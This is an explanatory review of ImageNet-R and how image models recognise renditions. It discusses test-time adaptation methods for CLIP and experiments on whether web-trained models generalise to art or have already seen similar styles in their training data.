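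Every image in ImageNet-R belongs to a class the network knows, so the benchmark doesn't test how the network handles unfamiliar objects, which would be common in real use. Li and Shelhamer mixed damaged pictures of ten familiar classes with pictures of house numbers, which the network had never learned. Adapting the network with Tent raised accuracy on the familiar classes from 81.7% to 85.3%, but made it worse at telling the two groups apart, with AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.70. A network adapting to a real collection of art could likewise become more confident about objects outside the classes it knows.

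### Adapting CLIP

Even before adaptation, CLIP is much more accurate on ImageNet-R than the photo-trained networks. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 adaptation methods with the same code. The unadapted ViT-B/16 version of CLIP was 73.98% accurate.

The best method, TPS, raised accuracy to 79.30%. It creates many altered views of each test picture, such as random crops, and keeps those for which CLIP's predictions are most confident. It then shifts the vectors for the class names to make the predictions for these views more certain. A few methods lowered accuracy, and C-TPT lowered it the most, to 71.66%.

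Some of the benefit comes from using several views of a picture. TPT, an older method, uses the selected views to adjust CLIP's text prompt, which consists of vectors instead of real words, and reached 76.52% accuracy. ZERO takes a vote among the selected views without adjusting anything and reached 76.67%. At least for TPT, the adjustment seems to give no benefit over a vote.

Other 2026 papers report smaller or similar gains. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) first brings the main directions of variation in the image vectors closer to those of the class-name vectors. Its best combination of methods raised CLIP's accuracy from 73.97% to 75.92%. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (Kim, Hwang and Cho, 2026) reached 79.2% by averaging CLIP's scores with those of a second image model, DINOv2, during adaptation. DINOv2 learned from its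 own large collection of images, so some of the gain may come from those images.

Small differences between these papers' results deserve little weight. All three tested the BATCLIP method on the same size of CLIP, and its accuracy on ImageNet-R was 76.0% in the first, 74.4% in the second and 72.6% in the third. This 3.4-point spread is larger than many of the improvements that adaptation papers report.

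## Do models trained on web images generalise to art, or have they already seen it?

CLIP and other models trained on web images do far better on renditions than classifiers trained on photographs, but web images include many drawings, paintings and toys. A high score on ImageNet-R could therefore mean that a model recognises objects in styles missing from its training data, or only that its training data included those styles. Experiments since 2020 mostly favour the second explanation, although they also show some generalisation to new styles.

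### A billion Instagram images

Hendrycks and colleagues reported the first sign that models pretrained on web images do better on renditions. The ImageNet-R error of a ResNeXt-101 fell from 57.5% to 24.2% when it was pretrained on about a billion Instagram images.

The error on ordinary photographs fell much less, from 6.2% to 4.1%. The line fitted earlier to six standard networks predicts about 56% accuracy on renditions for a network this accurate on photographs. The Instagram network reached 75.8%, so its effective robustness was about 20 points, compared with 11 for a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. The 56% figure is a slight extrapolation, because none of the six networks was as accurate on photographs.

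The supplement describes the improvement as "a massive 37.5%", which is probably a mistake, because the two error rates differ by 33.3 percentage points, a relative reduction of 58%.

Instagram has many renditions, so Hendrycks and colleagues did not treat the result as proof of generalisation. Without seeing the training images, they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this network.

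### CLIP and a ResNet with the same ImageNet accuracy

CLIP made the question more pressing because it did well on ImageNet-R without any training on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's model, compared the best version of CLIP with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both classified 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but on ImageNet-R CLIP scored 88.9% and the ResNet 37.7%.

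CLIP's score is higher on renditions than on photographs because ImageNet-R has fewer classes, and fewer that are easy to confuse. The 88.9% is the largest CLIP model's score. The smaller ViT-B/16, which researchers often use in experiments on test-time adaptation, scores about 74% before adaptation.

The researchers then fitted a new final layer to CLIP's image vectors, using ImageNet's labelled photographs. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post announcing the model, reports this raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost 10%. On ImageNet-R, accuracy fell by 4.7 points. The image encoder stayed the same, so the loss came entirely from replacing the text descriptions of the classes with a layer fitted to photographs. But this loss is small compared with the 51-point difference between CLIP and the ResNet, so most of that difference must have another source.

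An appendix to OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* says that CLIP's gain on ImageNet-R probably reflects creative content in the training data, which is close to the explanation Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested for Instagram. OpenAI's announcement also warns that CLIP generalises poorly to images its training data do not cover. For example, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, CLIP was 88% accurate and people were 99.75% accurate. Handwritten digits are much simpler than most of the pictures in ImageNet-R, so CLIP's success with art is unlikely to come from a general ability to cope with unfamiliar styles.

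*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found a similar limit. Zero-shot CLIP models were more accurate than standard ImageNet models on six of seven natural distribution shifts, but generally no more robust on the rest of the benchmark. The seventh shift was the set of new ImageNet photographs that Recht and colleagues collected, where having learned from many styles would give CLIP little advantage.

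*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, so outsiders could not check how much art it contained and had to rely on OpenAI's own analysis of its overlap with test sets. Later researchers therefore trained their own CLIP models on public data.

### Is it the language or the images?

CLIP differs from a standard classifier in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Alex Fang, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues tried to separate five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which trains CLIP to distinguish matched image-caption pairs from mismatched ones. They could set aside the number of images because it does not affect effective robustness.

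To test the effect of captions, the researchers needed the same images with and without text. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they looked up the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images. In the resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, the text includes the class name for 94% of the images. The researchers trained one ResNet-50 on the images and captions with CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels.

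The two kinds of model followed roughly the same line when the team plotted accuracy on shifted images against accuracy on ImageNet, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. The best caption-trained model scored only 31.5% on ImageNet and 10.9% on ImageNet-R, which leaves open whether language helps more accurate models. The team also trained a CLIP model on all of ImageNet, using simple sentences that contained the class name as captions. This model reached 76.6% on ImageNet but was only as robust as an ordinary classifier.

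Starting the caption-trained models with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised their accuracy but did not improve their effective robustness either.

A second experiment kept the web images but removed most of the language. The team used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP becomes more robust when trained on this set. They first trained a vision transformer on the images alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches differently altered copies of the same picture. They then labelled 1.7 million of the images by searching their captions for ImageNet class names, and trained the network to predict these labels.

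| Training on YFCC-15M | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class names found in captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model had no language model, yet its effective robustness was close to CLIP's. The robustness seems to come from training on a huge variety of images. Captions seem to help only indirectly, by making such training possible without paying anyone to label the images.

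The remaining two possible causes, prompts and contrastive training, did not explain CLIP's robustness either. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, the prompts that raised effective robustness did so only by lowering accuracy, and mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Models trained on ImageNet photographs with contrastive methods showed little or no effective robustness.

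*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports the main result. CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions were no more robust than standard ImageNet classifiers, and both typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted test sets. CLIP models trained on large web datasets were much more robust. Training them further on ImageNet removed only part of this advantage.

Fang and colleagues established that the training images matter, but not which property of them matters. Web photographs cover a wider range of angles, places and lighting than ImageNet's, which might teach a network to recognise objects by features that survive in a drawing. That would be generalisation. But web images also include drawings, and a network that did well on art because it had trained on those would mostly not be generalising.

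### Removing the closest matches

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP does well because its training data contain images very similar to the test images. They used LAION-400M, the dataset used to train OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They measured the similarity of two images as the cosine between their vectors from a CLIP image encoder, which reflects both content and style.

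LAION was closer than ImageNet's training set to both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. It contained near duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. The reverse was true for ImageNet's validation photographs, of which 0.14% had near duplicates in LAION and 2.67% had them in ImageNet's training set.

CLIP was also more accurate on test images that had a close match in its training data. It classified 35% of sketches correctly when the nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when LAION contained a copy. The copies may not have caused this, because a sketch that appears on many websites may be a clear, conventional drawing that would be easy to recognise anyway.

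The team therefore removed images and trained CLIP again. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and used that similarity as a limit. They deleted a LAION image x if, for any test image t,

s(t, x) > max s(t, y)

where s is the similarity and the maximum is over all ImageNet training images y.

Suppose the ImageNet image closest to a test sketch of a tiger is a tiger photograph with a similarity of 0.60. A tiger sketch at 0.85 and a tiger cartoon at 0.70 would both be removed from LAION, but a teapot sketch at 0.45 would stay. After the team has done this for every test image, none has a closer match in LAION than in ImageNet.

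Before this step, Mayilvahanan and colleagues had reduced LAION to about 200 million images by removing duplicates and near duplicates within it, which hardly affected CLIP's accuracy. They then deleted another 5.6 million images to match ImageNet's similarity to ImageNet-R, and 8.2 million to match its similarity to ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's accuracy on these test sets fell only slightly, and they concluded that close matches could not be the main reason for its performance.

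The experiment is good evidence that CLIP has not memorised the test, but much weaker evidence that it generalises from photographs to art. Similarity depends on content as well as style, so a tiger sketch can be closer to a tiger photograph than to a sketch of something else. The rule therefore leaves sketches like the teapot in the example in the training data, and from millions of such pictures a network can learn how pen lines represent solid objects.

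### From copied images to familiar styles

Mayilvahanan, Roland Zimmermann and others from the same group took up this problem in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They distinguish sample contamination, where the training data include copies of test images, from domain contamination, where the training data include images in the style of the test set, whatever their subject. The earlier experiment had corrected only for sample contamination.

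To correct for the second, they had to find the renditions among 200 million web images. They used the two classifiers from their audit of ImageNet-R, with the strict thresholds at which 98% of the selected validation images were correct. Of the 19,000 LAION images they had labelled by hand, they used 13,000 to train the classifiers, 3,000 to choose the thresholds and 3,000 for a final test.

The first classifier, for natural images, was a large CLIP model adapted to predict the three labels (natural, rendition and ambiguous). The second, for renditions, estimated how much more likely an image was to come from one group than the other.

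Such strict thresholds miss a lot. At these settings, the first classifier found only 41% of the natural images in the validation set, and the second found 35% of the renditions. That was acceptable because the team wanted two clean training sets and could afford to throw away most of LAION. The default thresholds give a more balanced estimate of what a dataset contains:

| Training data | Number of images | Renditions, strict thresholds | Renditions, default thresholds |
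|---|---|---|---|
| LAION without internal duplicates | 199.7 million | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| The same, without the closest matches to six test sets | 187.5 million | 6.4% | 11.8% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.28 million | 0.4% | 1.2% |

On either estimate, LAION has more than ten times ImageNet's share of renditions. In absolute numbers, LAION has at least 16 million renditions, while ImageNet has roughly 5,000 to 15,000.

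The second row of the table helps explain the 2023 result. After the team removed the closest matches to ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and four sets of photographs, about 12 million clear renditions were left, three quarters of the original number, so CLIP still had plenty of art to learn from.

### Training CLIP without renditions

The strict classifiers produced two datasets, LAION-Natural with about 57 million natural images and LAION-Rendition with about 16 million renditions. The team left out everything else, including the ambiguous images.

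They trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural, using the ViT-B/32 vision transformer. For comparison, they trained the same design on versions of LAION-Natural with 13 million or 16 million of the natural images replaced by renditions, and on images drawn at random from LAION. Each training set contained 57 million images.

The tests covered seven sets of renditions: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five from DomainNet, a dataset with paintings, clip art, sketches, infographics and quick doodles. For photographs, the team used five sets, including ImageNet's validation set. They also cleaned every test set with the strict classifiers, so that the rendition sets contained hardly any photographic texture and the photograph sets hardly any art. The table shows average accuracy:

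| Training images (57 million in each case) | Photographs, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests | Photographs, original tests | Renditions, original tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% | 36.9% | 41.5% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% | 37.6% | 40.7% |

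Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on the cleaned rendition sets from 17.8% to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs fell by less than one point. The model trained only on natural images had therefore learned the objects about as well as the mixed-data model, but was much worse at recognising them in art.

All of these accuracies are far below the 88.9% of OpenAI's best CLIP. The models are smaller and were trained on less data. The averages also include difficult material such as doodles, so the 17.8% does not estimate accuracy on ImageNet-R alone. But ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch showed the same pattern when the team plotted them separately. CLIP trained on natural images was much closer in effective robustness to an ImageNet classifier than to CLIP trained on renditions. On shifted photographs, the choice of training set made almost no difference to CLIP's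 effective robustness.

The random LAION images contain an estimated 4.5 to 8 million renditions, at most about half as many as the 13-million mixture, yet the model trained on them did nearly as well on art. Ambiguous images, such as photographs of objects with drawings on them, may be part of the reason, since the mixture lacks them. The first few million renditions may also bring most of the benefit. This would fit the smaller experiment by Singer and colleagues, in which about 50 drawings per class were enough to teach a photo-trained network to recognise line drawings.

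The study also tested whether the few renditions in ImageNet's training set help networks recognise renditions. The team removed from the training set any images that did not look clearly natural, which left about a million, and trained ResNet-50s on different amounts of the remaining images. These networks did about as well on renditions as networks trained on the same number of images from the full set. An ordinary ResNet-50's 36% accuracy on ImageNet-R therefore seems to come from what it learned from photographs.

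### How clean was the training set?

In the final test, 95% of the images that the first classifier selected as natural were natural. That test had equal numbers of natural, rendition and ambiguous images, while natural images are the largest group in LAION, so the share of mistakes in LAION-Natural is probably lower. But even if only 1% of LAION-Natural were renditions, it would contain more than half a million of them, far more than ImageNet does. A CLIP model trained on no art at all might therefore score below 17.8%.

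The strict threshold could also have had the opposite effect, making the model trained on LAION-Natural somewhat worse at generalising to art than one trained on every kind of photograph. The threshold kept the images that looked most clearly like photographs and discarded more than half of the natural ones, perhaps including many that were faded, blurred or heavily edited. Such photographs have less surface detail, so a network trained on them might learn to rely less on texture.

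The team did not control which objects appeared in each training set either. If web users mostly draw animals and photograph furniture, swapping photographs for drawings changes the subjects as well as the style. Accuracy on photographs stayed nearly constant, which suggests that this was not a large problem overall, although it could still have affected individual classes.

Both studies are needed to judge whether CLIP has "already seen" the test. In the 2023 experiment, copies and very close matches of the test images contributed little to CLIP's performance, but in the later one, other pictures in the same broad styles contributed a great deal. CLIP can learn something from a drawn teapot that helps it recognise a drawn tiger. This is a useful kind of generalisation, but not the generalisation from photographs to art that ImageNet-R was designed to test.

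### How much art does a model need?

The team combined the two clean datasets in different proportions while keeping the total number of images fixed. A mixture gave the best average accuracy over photographs and renditions, and the best proportions were similar for training sets of different sizes.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* gives two conflicting ranges for the best ratio of renditions to natural images. The main text puts it between 1:3 and 1:1, while the caption of the results figure puts it between 1:1 and 3:1. One of them probably has the order reversed. Only an equal mixture falls within both ranges.

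The accuracies for the 57-million-image sets do not show which version is right. One set has 13 million renditions, and another has 16 million, so their ratios of renditions to other images are about 1:3.4 and 1:2.6. The second did slightly better overall, as expected under either version. The team had no more renditions, so they could not test a higher proportion at this size. It would be sensible to test both ranges before using this result to choose training data.

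In another experiment, CLIP models were trained on a fixed number of natural images plus increasing numbers of renditions. When the fixed number was larger, the models needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on art. Photographs therefore do teach CLIP something it can use on drawings, but inefficiently, since a small number of renditions gave higher accuracy on art than a much larger number of extra photographs.

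Adding renditions also improved accuracy on photographs a little at first, but the benefit soon levelled off. Extra photographs helped much more there.

### Would more photographs be enough?

The largest set of natural images had 57 million, while OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs and some later models from billions. Perhaps a model trained only on photographs needs hundreds of millions of them before it can recognise drawings.

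Mayilvahanan's team replied to this objection by comparing models across sizes. They trained CLIP on 4, 16, 30, 45 and 57 million natural images and on equally large random samples of LAION, and divided the accuracy of the first by that of the second:

relative accuracy = accuracy with natural images only / accuracy with random LAION images

The ratio was around 1 or higher on the cleaned photograph sets, but about 0.4 on most of the cleaned rendition sets, where it stayed about the same as the training sets grew. For the largest models, the ratio of the averages in the table is 17.8 / 39.6, or 0.45. If extra photographs could replace renditions, the ratio should have risen, so the team sees no sign that more data would change the result.

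This argument is reasonable for somewhat larger datasets, but weaker for the largest. The experiments cover a 14-fold range of dataset sizes, and going from 57 million to 400 million images would be another sevenfold increase. A constant ratio would also mean that when a CLIP model trained on ordinary web data reached 90% on a set of renditions, its counterpart trained only on photographs would reach only about 40%. That may be true, but both models were far from such accuracies in these experiments. Once the first model has little room to improve, any further progress by the second will raise the ratio.

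A direct test looks possible. The strict threshold kept 28% of LAION's images as natural, so collecting 400 million natural images would mean filtering about 1.4 billion web images. Training would take more resources than filtering. The team's roughly 28 small models already took about 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

The study used only one CLIP architecture, ViT-B/32, so it cannot rule out that another design would generalise better from photographs. It relies instead on earlier work, including that of Fang and colleagues, in which models trained on the same images had similar effective robustness despite different designs and training methods. Most of that evidence comes from models whose training data already included images similar to the test images. It makes a large exception unlikely, but a method designed specifically to generalise from photographs to drawings might be one.

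### How much room is left on ImageNet-R?

Researchers still use ImageNet-R to compare new image encoders. *IronViT* (2026), which introduces a general-purpose encoder, includes it as one of five zero-shot tests, alongside ImageNet, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and the new photographs collected by Recht and colleagues. Meta's PE-Core and Google's SigLIP2, both trained directly on images and text, had the best averages. Three of the five sets consist of photographs, so the encoder with the best average may not be the most accurate on art.

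Models like these have limited room to improve on the 200-class version of ImageNet-R. The best CLIP model from 2021 misclassified 11.1% of the images, or about 3,330. The relabelling project by Volkov and colleagues suggests that roughly 456 of the 30,000 labels are wrong, in which case a perfect recogniser would score about 98.5%, less than 10 points above the 2021 result.

The same project gives a rough indication of how newer models do. It compared the answers of SigLIP2-g and GPT-5.4, a general model that works with text and images. Both matched the label on about 21,490 images, or 72% of the set. They disagreed on 7,378 more, where at most one of them can be right, so their average accuracy was no higher than 84%.

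That would be surprisingly low for 2026 if the models had only 200 classes to choose from, since CLIP had reached 88.9% five years earlier. More likely, they were choosing among many more classes. If so, ImageNet-R is still a useful test of whether a model can name the object in a picture without a short list of options. Some of the disagreements may also involve pictures with two defensible labels.

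Small differences between high scores are hard to interpret. Chance alone makes an accuracy near 90% uncertain by about 0.4 points either way. Mislabelled images could shift it by more than a point, and details of the test can matter even more, as the 3.4-point spread in the results for BATCLIP suggests.

The meaning of an ImageNet-R score depends on the model's training data. For a network trained only on ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-R is still a difficult test of generalisation from photographs to art. For a model trained on web images, it measures how well the model recognises common objects in popular styles. This is useful for tasks such as searching a museum's collection, where it doesn't matter whether the model learned from art or generalised to it. The test can also detect losses in accuracy, such as the 4.7 points that CLIP lost when OpenAI fitted a new final layer to photographs.

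### Newer tests of style

Testing on cleaned datasets is one way to make the comparison stricter. These include a cleaned ImageNet-R, 34,564 images from ImageNet-Sketch, and separate DomainNet sets of 36,020 paintings, 30,536 pieces of clip art, 48,974 sketches, 59,353 doodles and 14,957 infographics. The DomainNet sets let researchers report accuracy for each style, which a single ImageNet-R score does not. However, DomainNet has many classes that ImageNet lacks, so standard ImageNet classifiers can be tested on only part of it.

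Other recent tests, such as Stylized Meta-Album, create the styles artificially. Combining many subjects with many styles lets researchers change one while holding the other constant, but the results may not apply to art made by people.

A new set of test images cannot by itself solve the problem of domain contamination. Any style common enough to supply thousands of test images is probably already on the web, and outsiders cannot check whether a model has seen it if the developer does not publish the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* therefore specifies the training images as well as the test images. Its team prepared LAION-Natural for release so that others can train new methods on photographs and then test them on art.

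The study removed all renditions together, so it does not show whether a model that has learned from paintings and cartoons can recognise embroidery or origami. Testing this with the same approach would mean sorting LAION's renditions by style, leaving out one style at a time, and training a new model for each.
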